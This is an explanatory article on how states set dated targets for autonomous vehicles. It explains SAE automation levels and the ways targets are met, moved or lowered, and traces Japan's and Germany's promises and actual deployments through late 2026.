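# When states set deployment dates for immature autonomous technology

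## What does it mean for a state to set a date for autonomous technology?

Since the 1990s, governments have announced dates by which machines, mainly cars and buses but also lorries and weapons, will work without a human at the controls. A dated commitment is a state's public statement that a particular capability or service will exist by a particular time. It may appear in a law, plan, roadmap or speech. In one of the best-known examples, Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, promised a government council on 30 March 2018 that "we will realize an autonomous driving society" by the 2020 Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Council on Investments for the Future*, 2018, provisional translation).

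Other official texts word the pledge differently. SIP-adus, the Cabinet Office's research programme on automated driving, later described it as achieving automated driving "at" the Games, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *東京臨海部実証実験*, a leaflet on trials along the Tokyo waterfront, also uses "at". A few shuttles beside the stadiums would fulfil this version, but it is hard to say what would fulfil the original pledge. To judge whether a government kept its date, one has to know what it promised for that date and what evidence would show that it had done so.

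### Levels of automation

Most promises about automated vehicles use terms from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) splits driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. A vehicle's level depends on how the person and the system share these jobs and on who provides the fallback, meaning who deals with the situation when the system fails or reaches its limits.

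| Level | Who does what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | The driver does everything; the car may warn, or brake for a moment | Automatic emergency braking; ordinary cruise control |
| 1, driver assistance | The system either steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2, partial automation | The system steers, brakes and accelerates; the driver watches the road and remains responsible | A motorway assistant that holds lane and distance |
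| 3, conditional automation | The system drives under set conditions; the driver may look away but must take over after an alert | A traffic-jam system for motorways |
| 4, high automation | The system drives without any human fallback, within set places and conditions | A driverless airport shuttle; a robotaxi |
| 5, full automation | The system drives wherever a typical driver could | A car that takes a sleeping passenger from any address to any other |

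Cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Emergency braking is also Level 0, because it acts only for a moment and SAE International counts only sustained driving as automation.

The most important distinctions are between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 2 a person watches the road the whole time. At Level 3 the person may read a book but remains the fallback. If a radar sensor fails, the car sounds an alert, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes over. At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback. If one of its computers fails, a backup brings the vehicle to a safe stop, even if the occupant is asleep.

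The standard warns against reading the levels as grades, as people tend to do, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The maker assigns the level according to what the system is meant to do, and no set of tests can measure it. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to step in. A ministry could truthfully announce Level 4 vehicles on its roads even if every one had a human driver.

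Fractions of a level have no meaning in the standard because they blur how driving is divided between the driver and the system. Carmakers use such labels anyway. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) lists "L2.5" and "L2.9" among the claims that Chinese firms have made for their driver assistance. WardsAuto describes a supervised "Level 2++" system that Mercedes-Benz chose for its 2026 S-Class in the United States instead of an updated Level 3 system.

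### Where the system works

A level describes who drives, but not where or under what conditions. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions a system is designed for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight and at up to 25 miles per hour. An accurate description of a system includes both its level and its domain, except at Levels 0 and 5, where there is no domain to state.

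A government that promised "Level 4 by 2020" without specifying where the vehicles would operate could have claimed on the day of the announcement that it had already met its target. Driverless airport shuttles, which run on closed tracks with barriers on either side, have been Level 4 vehicles for many decades by SAE's account.

"Self-driving" is even less precise. The standard avoids the word because people use it for vehicles with no driver aboard, vehicles whose occupants have nothing to do, and vehicles that do any part of the driving. "Self-driving by 2025" could mean any of these, in any domain.

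Level 4 services vary widely in scale. In May 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported the start of Japan's first, in the town of Eiheiji. It used a seven-seat electric cart on about two kilometres of walking trail, with one person at a remote screen looking after up to three carts. According to Akihabara News' *Driverless Vehicles Hit the Road in Japan*, the service had a top speed of 12 km/h and ran on weekends and public holidays. By April 2024, 1,348 people had ridden it, mostly tourists, according to Arab News Japan. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open in 14 American cities by September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. At that rate, Waymo gives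 about as many rides in California every forty minutes as Eiheiji had passengers in its first eleven months.

Yet the launch in Eiheiji attracted a lot of attention. According to *Toward a Self-Driving Future*, a 2023 nippon.com article, it looked to the average observer as if roads would soon be full of self-driving cars.

A system's domain can also grow while its level stays the same. Waymo's grows by adding territory. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) describes an expansion carried out within about a week. The domains of Level 3 cars grow by speed, and a driver would find Level 3 cars with different limits very different to own. BMW's system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that the company planned to withdraw it because it was expensive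 and useful in few situations. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) reports that the first Level 3 car China approved from the maker Changan may drive itself in a single lane, in congestion, at up to 50 km/h, on selected roads in Chongqing. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that the carmaker BYD had permission to test Level 3 at that speed in December 2026.

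### What "immature" means

A technology is immature when it works in demonstrations but nobody knows how often it fails in ordinary use. It may turn out to be safe, but a demonstration can hardly show that. If a vehicle crashes on average *r* times per kilometre, the chance that it covers *n* kilometres without a crash is about e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5 percent once *rn* exceeds 3. A crash-free run of *n* kilometres therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above 3/*n*. A crash-free demonstration of 1,000 kilometres is still compatible with a crash every 350 kilometres or so, which would be a terrible record for a human driver. Organisers also tend to pick the route and the weather and keep engineers close by, so even this weak result may not hold in bad weather with the public aboard.

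Eiheiji shows the gap on a small scale. The town had run a Level 3 service, with a person ready to take over, since 2021, and in spring 2023 the authorities approved both the carts and their driverless operation. That October, a cart hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. Nobody aboard was hurt. The camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, an ordinary obstacle on a path for walkers and cyclists. The service stopped until the following March while engineers improved the cart's vision.

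Whether an autonomous system is mature depends on the conditions it operates in. Driverless airport shuttles are mature, but a vehicle with the same level of automation may be far from mature in mixed traffic and rain. When a government sets a deployment date for a mature technology, the open questions are about money and construction. When the technology is immature, the government is also guessing the results of tests that nobody has run yet.

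### Who lets the vehicle onto the road

Announcements often confuse three legal instruments that govern whether a finished vehicle can reach the public: type approval, self-certification and operating permits. Type approval is a regulator's certificate, issued before sale, that a vehicle model meets the technical rules. The European Union uses type approval, and CCID's *主要国家和地区智能网联汽车技术与政策对比分析* (2025), a comparison of national policies from a Chinese government research institute, notes that since 2022 the EU has had a uniform procedure for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its model meets the federal standards, and the federal regulator checks afterwards and can force a recall. An operating permit lets a named operator run certain vehicles in a certain place, and in the United States the individual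 states are largely responsible for regulating vehicle use. Eiheiji needed both a certificate for the vehicle and a permit to operate it. METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023), from Japan's industry ministry, records the approval of the vehicle on 30 March 2023, and METI (2023) records the permission to operate it on 11 May. China combined the two for its first Level 3 cars. Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* says that both models had passed the ministry's product tests and safety evaluations, and that each approval also set a speed limit for automated driving. A test permit, such as BYD's, does not guarantee that the vehicle will become available to the public.

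A deployment date puts different people under pressure depending on who certifies the technology. When a regulator must approve every model before sale, a minister who announces a year sets a deadline for the government's own inspectors. Inspectors don't face that deadline where makers certify themselves, because no government approval is needed before sale.

### What the state dates, and with what force

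States have set dates for legal reform, demonstrations, services, shares of sales and numbers of vehicles. Japan set dates for the first four, most of them in 2020. The Cabinet Secretariat's *自動運転に係る制度整備大綱*, an outline of legal reform that the government adopted in April 2018, called for a review by 2020 of the rules that Level 3 and above would need. Demonstrations on the waterfront were to start in autumn 2019. The Japan Times (2018) reported a draft strategy with self-driving services on public roads by 2020 and in more than 100 places by 2030, along with a warning that a slow response would leave the country behind in a global race. The transport ministry, MLIT, wanted automatic braking on at least 90 percent of new passenger cars by 2020, although the technology was already on sale and SAE does not count it as driving automation. The clearest example of a date for a number of vehicles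 comes from the United States, where Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

A government has less control over each successive item on that list. It can pass a law by a given year if it has the votes, and it can stage a demonstration if it pays for one. A service needs an operator and passengers. A target share of sales depends on what millions of buyers choose, unless the state compels manufacturers to meet it.

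Dates also differ in the consequences of missing them, which are smallest for a forecast. In 2017 MLIT published "expected" times for market launch, including driverless services in limited areas by 2020, but it listed them under a heading about goals, which blurred the distinction between forecast and target. Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026) reports that the general manager of China Changan Automobile Group predicted Level 3 mass production in 2027 and commercial Level 4 operations in 2028. Although the company is state-owned, this is a company forecast, not a commitment by the Chinese state.

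A roadmap target binds ministries and firms to a shared plan, which they can rewrite in the next edition. Examples are South Korea's 2027 date for commercial Level 4 vehicles, in a roadmap that CCID cites, and Japan's aim of Level 4 services in at least 40 places by around fiscal 2025, which appears in Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023). A political pledge puts a named person's reputation behind the date, and its wording can become firmer with repetition. In November 2015 Abe said only that he wanted driverless services and automated motorway driving to become possible for the Games, according to the Government of Japan's *We Are Tomodachi Winter 2018* (2018). By 2018 the wording had changed from "we want to ensure" to "we will realize".

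The Games suited a showcase well because an event has a set date and an audience. An event can also be postponed for reasons unrelated to the technology, as when SIP-adus postponed a joint test-ride event with the carmakers because of the pandemic.

Statutory deadlines have the force of law, but their effect depends on whom they bind and what they require. In 2000 the US Congress wrote into a defence act the goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, with no penalty for failure. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*, China's standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It binds carmakers but does not guarantee that any car will drive itself. The delivery quota is the strictest form, because named firms must supply a given quantity or pay a penalty. The classic example, from outside driving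 automation, is California's 1990 requirement that the largest carmakers make 2 percent of the cars they offered for sale in the state emission-free by 1998.

### How a date can end

Suppose a ministry promises driverless buses in fifty towns by 2025. The date is *met* if fifty towns have driverless buses in regular service by the end of that year. It is *met in name* if the result fits the wording of the promise but lacks the scale or the service. For example, each town might have held only a two-week pilot, a limited trial meant for learning rather than regular service, or the buses might be designed for Level 4 but carry an attendant who does much of the driving. The date has *moved* if the goal stays the same but the time is later, whether the ministry publishes a new year or the buses just enter service in 2028. The goal is *lowered* if the next plan keeps the year but reduces the target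 to ten towns or to Level 2 buses. It is *dropped* if the ministry withdraws it, or if later plans omit it without replacing it.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. A plan revised to twenty towns by 2027 has both a later date and a lower goal. A plan for a hundred towns by 2030 sounds more ambitious than the old one, but it still postpones what was promised for 2025. Silence is hard to classify because a government seldom announces that it has given up on a target, and the best evidence is often the first roadmap that omits it.

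Deciding whether a target was met or only met in name takes the most judgement, because it depends on what the original statement led people to expect. This is easy to check when the statement gives a number, a level and a domain. When it gives none of these, as with Abe's "autonomous driving society", one has to check whether the targets that the same government published around the same time were met.

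## What did Japan promise, and what was running when the dates came?

Japan's government issued a national plan for automated driving, the Public-Private ITS Initiative/Roadmaps, in June 2014 and revised it every year. ITS stands for intelligent transport systems, which use information technology to link vehicles and roads. The plan came from the IT Strategic Headquarters, a body of ministers and experts under the prime minister. Mori (2021), in *Public-Private ITS Initiative/Roadmaps*, traces the editions for Japan's Digital Agency and gives roughly 2030 as the first date for commercialisation.

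Within two years, 2020 had become the main target date. In October 2015 Nissan, Toyota, Honda and other carmakers announced plans to bring automated driving to motorways by 2020, and a month later Abe said he wanted automated driving for the Games. The 2030 date may have covered more demanding systems, but by Mori's account ministries and companies were working toward "realizing automated driving by 2020". That date seems to have come from the Games rather than from any test result.

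### A date for each level

The government's research programme set a date for each level of automation. The Cabinet Office's *Automated Driving System*, a brochure from around 2018, lists Level 2 by 2017, Level 3 by 2020 and Level 4 by 2025. The Level 2 system was to use traffic-light and congestion data.

In an interview in the same brochure, the programme's director, Toyota executive Seigo Kuzumaki, promised a "highly advanced (SAE Level 2)" system by 2020, as a step toward Level 3. Elsewhere the brochure gives 2020 as the date for Level 3 on motorways. Both could be true if Kuzumaki meant Level 2 on ordinary roads, the division the roadmaps eventually adopted, but he didn't say so. Either way, the programme was still working on a Level 2 goal three years after its first Level 2 date.

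By 2019 the plan had separate tracks for private cars, freight and passenger services. SIP-adus' one-page summary, *Public-Private ITS Initiative/Roadmaps 2019*, shows all three reaching Level 4 around 2025, with driverless passenger services starting earlier in a few areas and then spreading.

The dates hardly changed in the next edition, but some of the wording was loose. SIP-adus's report on its own milestones gives "by 2025" for Level 4 trucks on motorways, while Mori's table gives "2025 or later", which sets no deadline. A footnote to that table also defines the dates as target times by which the government should make efforts to enable companies to commercialise the technology, so the government could meet them without any vehicles on the road.

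### What ran in 2020 and 2021

The table compares the main targets in Mori's list with the vehicles and services that appeared, since those are what a member of the public would have expected.

| Target | Date | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 on ordinary roads | By 2020 | Lane-keeping and distance control on main roads, but no help at traffic lights or crossroads | Met in name |
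| Level 3 on motorways | Around 2020 | One Honda model, from March 2021 | Met in name |
| Level 4 driverless services in limited areas | By 2020 | First Level 4 service on a public path in May 2023 | Moved |
| Level 4 cars on motorways | Around 2025 | State support for cars at "Level 2++", which the driver must supervise | Lowered |
| Level 4 trucks on motorways | 2025 or later | Level 2 test runs; services expected in fiscal 2027 | Moved |

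Level 3 was the promise Japan came closest to keeping. Honda obtained type approval for an automated version of its Legend saloon in November 2020, once new laws allowed such cars, and put it on the market in March 2021, the last month of Japan's 2020 fiscal year. It was the first Level 3 car on sale anywhere. The government had promised cars "able to drive themselves on expressways". The Legend fit that description, but its system took over only in motorway congestion, and Honda offered just 100 cars, all on lease, so hardly anyone in Japan could have used one.

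The driverless services are harder to judge because officials counted them as achieved. Mori dates the achievement to November 2019, when a vehicle ran without a driver in a lane reserved for automated vehicles, an operation he calls equivalent to Level 4. It ran there for more than a year without an accident. From April 2021 it ran on public roads, but only at Level 2. Airport shuttles had worked in such protected spaces for decades, and the plan had surely meant more than that. Mori's other example, the service that started in Eiheiji in March 2021, was only Level 3.

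Eiheiji's carts reached Level 4 in May 2023, which allows a rough measure of the delay. The slip ratio is the time a goal took divided by the time promised, so 1 means on time. The end of 2020 was 61 months after Abe's remarks of November 2015, and the Eiheiji opening was 90 months after them, so the ratio is about 1.5. This is generous, because it counts a service in one small town as meeting a national goal.

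In March 2018 Abe pledged an "autonomous driving society" by the Games. The trials on Tokyo's waterfront, the part that the state could deliver by itself, did go ahead. SIP-adus later recorded that Abe's speech also included a plan to send traffic-light data to vehicles there. The organisers postponed the Games to 2021 because of the pandemic. That summer Toyota's e-Palette shuttles drove athletes around their village with an operator aboard, until one hit a Paralympian and the service paused. This met the weaker version of the pledge, that there would be automated driving at the Games. The stronger version, an autonomous driving society, was met in name at best, since Japan had a hundred Level 3 cars, a few carts in Eiheiji and no Level 4 service on an ordinary public road.

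The later targets for cars and trucks slipped more quietly. The current plan, *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), from the government's council for a digital society (デジタル社会推進会議), describes the transport ministry's vision. Level 4 would be the norm for public transport and long-distance lorries, while most private cars would have Level 2++ or better. A Level 2++ car can find its own way through ordinary streets, but the driver has to watch the road. The ministry wants to start certifying good Level 2++ systems by the end of 2026. That is a sensible safety policy, but it falls well short of the Level 4 private car that was due around 2025.

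Trucks have made more progress. Since March 2025, engineers have tested them at night in a priority lane on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei motorway. In March 2026, T2, a Japanese developer, drove a truck at Level 2 for about 500 km between the Tokyo and Osaka regions without manual intervention. The council aimed for Level 4 trucks from 2026 and now expects them in service in fiscal 2027.

All these dates were meant to help save lives. The research programme's target was fewer than 2,500 road deaths a year by 2020, down from 3,694 in 2017. In 2025 there were 2,547, still slightly above the target five years after the deadline.

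### From cars to places

After 2020 the government's main targets no longer concerned private cars. Official slides published by the software company FORUM8 describe the two approaches behind the policy. Makers of private cars raise the level of automation step by step and leave the owner free to drive anywhere. Operators of buses, taxis and lorries restrict the route first and remove the driver straight away. The second approach is technically easier, because engineers need to master only one route, and it addresses a shortage of bus drivers that rural voters feel. According to METI's *Mobility Digital Transformation(DX) Strategy* (2024), about 70 percent of ordinary bus businesses were unprofitable in fiscal 2018.

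Services on fixed routes are also easy to count, and the government began to set targets for the number of places that would have one. In its 2020 roadmap, it aimed for driverless services in 40 or more areas by around fiscal 2025, which ended on 31 March 2026. The target then became about 50. The Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan (JSAE, 2023) gives 50 locations around 2025 as an aim of RoAD to the L4, a project the industry ministry started in September 2021.

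In December 2023 the cabinet set a goal of Level 4 services in about 50 places around 2025 and in more than 100 by fiscal 2027, according to JTTRI (2025), a Japanese transport research institute. The draft strategy of 2018 had set 2030 as the date for reaching 100, so the cabinet brought the larger goal forward by about three years. At the time, Japan had one Level 4 service, the carts in Eiheiji, which had started in May and had been out of action since the accident in October.

 

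In March 2023, according to JSAE, a government subcommittee had already proposed criteria for what should count as a place: whether the project complied with the regulations, what type of vehicle it used, how public it was and whether it could last. A two-week trial would fail the last criterion. This mattered because many local projects, JSAE also reports, never got beyond trials.

### How many places there were

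According to a Cabinet Secretariat paper from May 2025, ten months before the deadline, more than 100 areas had held trials. Level 4 vehicles had run in only eight. The transport ministry named them in slides for a symposium at JTTRI (2025), including Eiheiji, the Osaka Expo site and a district near Haneda airport.

A year later the council for a digital society published the figures for fiscal 2025. Operators had tested buses, lorries and cars in more than 60 places during the year, and the authorities had issued 12 Level 4 permits in all by May 2026. The text of the roadmap does not compare either figure with the target of 50. Japan beat the target if trials count towards it, but the permits amount to about a quarter of it.

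The cabinet had promised Level 4 services, so permits are the better measure, but they still overstate how many services were running. A footnote in the roadmap lists all 12. Shiojiri appears twice, which leaves 11 places if Tome and Minamisanriku, which share a permit, are counted as one. The total is also cumulative. It includes Osaka, although the Expo was over, and Eiheiji, where the country's first Level 4 service stopped on 31 March 2026, as Toyo Keizai reported. The target fell due the same day. At most nine places could still have had a service.

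A bus with a Level 4 permit may still have a supervisor aboard. Japanese law requires the operator to appoint one, who may sit either in the vehicle or at a remote screen. The supervisor rode along on both the Hitachi bus line, which has its own roadway for part of the route, and the Expo shuttle, a full-size bus with 24 seats. Osaka Metro, which ran the shuttle, had permission for Level 4 on about 2.5 km of the 10.5 km round trip and used Level 2 on the rest (Osaka Metro, 2026). The shuttle was the first large bus in Japan to run at Level 4 among ordinary traffic, and it ran only while the Expo was open. The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026) reports that Level 4 tests in Japan had until then used small vehicles or kept a driver aboard.

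Services that ran all year with no staff aboard must therefore have been very few, though there is no official count of them. Even Eiheiji, the best-known case, ran only on weekends and public holidays.

Japan missed its target of 50 places by a wide margin. In March 2026 the government chose 13 areas for concentrated support, aiming for lasting Level 4 services there by about fiscal 2027. In effect, this postponed the old target by two years and cut it to about a quarter of its size. The goal of more than 100 places by fiscal 2027 isn't due until March 2028, but it looks out of reach. Between May 2025 and May 2026 the authorities issued four new permits. At that rate Japan would reach 50 in about 2035.

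Officials asked the 13 areas what obstacles they faced. In many of them, staff still had to take the wheel at station forecourts, on right turns (which cross oncoming traffic in Japan), and around parked cars and bicycles. Mobile reception was too weak in places for remote monitoring. Automated buses also cost more to run than ordinary ones, so most projects depended on subsidies, which the state grants for one year at a time. Only the first of these problems is about driving, so a town could solve it and still be unable to afford the service.

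### A new unit

In January 2026 the cabinet switched to a target based on the number of vehicles, aiming for 10,000 in automated services by fiscal 2030. Counting vehicles has advantages, because the old target treated a single village cart the same as a city's robotaxi fleet and so rewarded many small projects. The transport ministry had already begun to correct this in fiscal 2025 by steering subsidies toward large buses, taxis and systems in which one person monitors several vehicles.

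The change from counting places to counting vehicles also makes it harder to see what happened to the old target, because one count can't be converted into the other. The roadmap's new target covers "automated driving service vehicles" without specifying a level of automation, and the same document promotes both Level 4 and Level 2++ for buses and taxis. The target would be much easier to reach if supervised vehicles, such as those at Level 2++, counted. If only Level 4 vehicles count, Japan has to add about 170 a month from May 2026 until March 2031, starting from almost none.

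The plan has changed its name several times. A "vision" replaced the old roadmaps in 2022, and the Mobility Roadmaps followed from 2024, according to a Digital Agency talk published by FORUM8. To find out what became of a 2020 target, a reader has to follow it through three series of documents.

### Late 2026

The government acknowledges that it still has far to go. In デジタル庁's *モビリティ･ロードマップ2026の概要* (2026), a summary of the new roadmap, the Digital Agency writes that almost all projects are still trials and that real deployment should begin in fiscal 2027. In DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026), an official of the transport ministry's road bureau wrote in November that some American and Chinese cities already had commercial services and that Japan did not, partly because of strong public concern about safety.

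Some projects are moving from trials to regular service. In Tsukuba, a science city north-east of Tokyo, a bus company, the university and the telecoms firm KDDI announced that automated buses would enter full operation on a campus loop on 2 October 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *「筑波大学循環」で自動運転バスの本格運行が10月2日スタート* (2026). "Full operation" describes the timetable, not the level of automation. In central Nagoya, by contrast, three NTT group companies are running a weekday on-demand service for the prefecture as a trial that ends in March 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTドコモビジネスなど3社、名古屋市都心部で「自動運転×オンデマンド配車」の実証実験を9月より開始* (2026). Only a service like Tsukuba's could count toward a target for lasting services.

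The next dates all fall in 2027. The industry ministry plans to test public buses with no staff aboard from that fiscal year. Besides the driving, engineers have to automate what a bus driver does for passengers, such as opening the doors and changing the destination sign. The ministry describes these as tests, so they would not by themselves fulfil a promise of regular service.

Robotaxis may arrive from abroad at about the same time. Waymo has been preparing for Tokyo since 2025 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. On 30 October 2026, Waymo and Toyota announced that Toyota's bZ4X electric car, fitted with Waymo's system at a Toyota plant in Aichi, would start running in Japan in 2027. This is a company forecast, not a state commitment, though the roadmap mentions operators that aim to start robotaxi businesses in fiscal 2027. The announcement, トヨタ自動車 (2026), doesn't specify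 a city or the number of cars. The promised "initial operation" includes testing and validation, so a few test cars on the road by December 2027 would fulfil it.

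## What did Germany promise, and how far has it got?

Germany's parliament legalised each level of automation before companies had much to put on the road, whereas in Japan the dates for vehicles came first and officials changed the law to fit them. The German federal government's fullest timetable for services dates from December 2024, more than three years after the law that allows them.

### Laws before vehicles

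The German federal government (Bundesregierung) adopted its first strategy for automated and connected driving in September 2015, two months before Abe spoke of driverless services at the Olympics. The successor strategy, *Die Zukunft fährt autonom*, describes what followed, much of it legislation. A 2017 law allowed Level 3 cars, and a 2021 law allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. The cabinet adopted an ordinance with the detailed procedures on 23 February 2022, according to the Bundesregierung's *Autonomes Fahren in Deutschland*.

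In their 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised a legal basis for driverless vehicles by the end of the parliamentary term. They met this deadline with a law that took effect on 28 July 2021 (Bundesregierung, *Projekte zum autonomen Fahren*, 2024), two months before the election.

It is less clear whether the law came with a date for services. Descriptions of it often give 2022 as the year autonomous vehicles would enter regular operation. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), opens with the need for further steps toward regular operation but gives no year for them there. If 2022 was a target, Germany came closest to it in car parks, where the first cars began parking themselves without a driver that year. Autonomous vehicles were still not in regular operation on the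 roads in December 2024, as the government conceded in its new strategy.

The law was so far ahead of the vehicles that officials could not fully practise applying it. The federal vehicle authority, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several industry associations simulated the approval of an area for driverless operation, but had to leave out the drive through the area because they had no vehicle. A letter in parliament's lobbying register, *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026), asks for support to carry out the missing drive, about five years after the law.

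### The timetable of December 2024

The cabinet adopted the new strategy on 4 December 2024. It has eight goals, five of them with target years. By 2025 the federal and state governments would identify ways to fund autonomous services in public transport. By 2026 autonomous driving would move "seamlessly from trial operation into regular operation". By 2027 companies would have competitive services for public transport that could pay for themselves in the long run. By 2028 Germany would have the world's largest connected operating area, and by 2030 autonomous driving would be a "firm component" of a transport system linking road, rail and other modes.

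The government promised less than the target years suggest. For 2026 it promised only to work toward the change, and for 2027 only to support companies. The Japanese footnote similarly turned target years into dates for government effort. Of the first twelve measures behind the goals, eight have no year and are labeled "permanent tasks". Any measure that costs money depends on the ministries finding the funds within their existing budgets. The transport ministry (BMDV) didn't mention any of the target years in its English press release.

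The government used "regular operation", the term in its 2026 goal, in two ways. In one passage it wrote that the 2021 law already made regular operation possible in approved areas. In that sense, a single licensed shuttle running outside a trial would meet the goal. But in a footnote it defined regular operation as a permanent, area-wide standard service in public transport, outside projects and tests. Under that definition, Germany had about two years to put driverless buses on the road across the country.

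The government's own account of the market made that look very unlikely. Shuttle projects had finished their trials but weren't growing, German suppliers were leaving the market, and nobody was selling an autonomous shuttle ready for series production. It's hard to see why the government chose 2026, unless it wanted to push the industry.

### How big is the "largest" operating area?

The government's boldest goal, set for 2028, is to create "the world's largest contiguous operating area for autonomous vehicles", mainly by joining suitable motorways to cities. In German law, an operating area is the set of public roads on which an authority has approved driverless operation. The strategy doesn't give a size for the area, and size can be measured in several ways.

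Measuring the operating area in square kilometres favours a city fleet that covers every street, while measuring it in kilometres of road favours motorways. Someone would also have to decide whether an area counts once an authority approves it or only when vehicles use it every day. The Chinese company Momenta has a permit to test Level 4 robotaxis in cities throughout Germany, according to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*. If test permits counted, the operating area would already extend to the whole country, though every car in it might have a safety driver at the wheel who can take over.

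Whether Germany holds a record also depends on what others do, and Waymo keeps adding territory. The German government says its motorway network is the fourth longest in the world, so even if all of it were open to driverless lorries, three other countries could overtake Germany by opening their own networks.

For 2028, the ministry promises only to support the creation of the area, which according to the text means bringing together the companies and authorities involved. A goal that outsiders could check would need to specify a length of road, a type of vehicle and a minimum amount of traffic. For example, the government could promise that lorries with nobody aboard will run daily on 2,000 km of motorway by the end of 2028.

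### The vehicle authority's forecasts

The most concrete figures came from Richard Damm, president of the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal vehicle authority. Nine days before the cabinet adopted the strategy, the news agency dpa reported an interview in which he said he expected to approve autonomous buses for local public transport from 2026 (*Germany expects robo buses in 2026*, 2024). The buses would carry passengers in German cities by 2027 at the latest, and Hamburg might be the first city in Europe with a licence to run them. By 2030 there could be up to 10,000 autonomous shuttle buses on German roads.

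These are forecasts, not commitments by the state, although Damm's office decides on the approvals. The text of the dpa report says there "could be up to" 10,000 buses, but the line under the headline says the agency expects 10,000, which makes the upper end of a range look like the likely result.

EU type approval for Level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by the Bundestag's research service. The European Commission justified the limit partly by the small number of vehicles available. Reaching 10,000 buses would therefore take several models, purely national approvals or the rule change the German government wants.

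### Asked for numbers

In 2026 members of parliament twice asked the government to be more specific. The Greens asked when it would choose and open the model regions for autonomous driving that the new coalition had promised, how many vehicles each would have and how much money it would provide. They also asked for a timetable for making Germany a lead market. The government's February reply, *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives a single answer to all 17 questions, with no date, number of vehicles or sum. The government said the details would have to wait for a working group that the federal and state transport ministers had agreed in October 2025 to set up.

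The AfD, the largest opposition party, then asked for technological targets to 2030 and numerical milestones for the share of autonomous vehicles in traffic. The government gave no numerical milestones. The reply of 29 June, Bundesregierung's *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (2026), refers to the 2024 strategy, whose dated goals include no vehicle numbers, and to the February answer, which in turn refers to the working group.

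In the June reply, ministers wrote that German carmakers had established motorway pilots that lead the world. A month earlier, parliament's researchers had reported that Mercedes-Benz, like BMW, was dropping its approved Level 3 system, partly because few customers wanted it. According to the government, the KBA had issued the world's first type approval for an automated lane-keeping system, at up to 60 km/h, at the end of 2021, although Japan had approved Honda's Legend in 2020. The limit rose to 95 km/h in 2024. In November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren* reported that Mercedes had approval for a Level 2++ system, due to reach its customers in early 2027.

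### Who was driving in late 2026

To run a commercial driverless service in Germany, a company needs approval for the vehicle, approval for the operating area, registration for road use and a licence to carry passengers (Kizilirmak 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). A test permit is separate and easier to get. The states used to issue these permits, but under the 2022 ordinance the KBA grants them for automated vehicles (KBA, *Testing approval*). Most Level 4 passenger projects in Germany were still tests or pilots in September 2026, according to Kizilirmak.

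Authorities kept issuing test permits, including one in November for a shuttle called BumbleB to drive on public roads, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). In Berlin, an autonomous minibus completed a test drive with the inspection organisation TÜV in June, and Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* gives 2028 as the earliest year the technology could enter service.

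The clearest example of a vehicle without a safety driver is an electric Level 4 lorry that carries groceries for the supermarket chain Lidl in Hesse. It has no cab, so nobody can sit at the wheel. *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reports that the lorry has the KBA's approval and had been running for a few weeks by September.

Hamburg, which Damm thought might come first, has two self-driving fleets. Moia, a Volkswagen subsidiary that runs shared minibuses, began carrying passengers in its self-driving electric buses on 15 July 2026. trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026) reported that only selected residents who had registered in advance could book. Tageblatt's *Hamburg* (2026) reported that the buses serve the districts of Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek with a safety driver aboard. By early December more than 1,000 people could book rides.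 The city's own transport company, Hochbahn, hopes to open its buses to employees from January 2027 and to selected customers after that.

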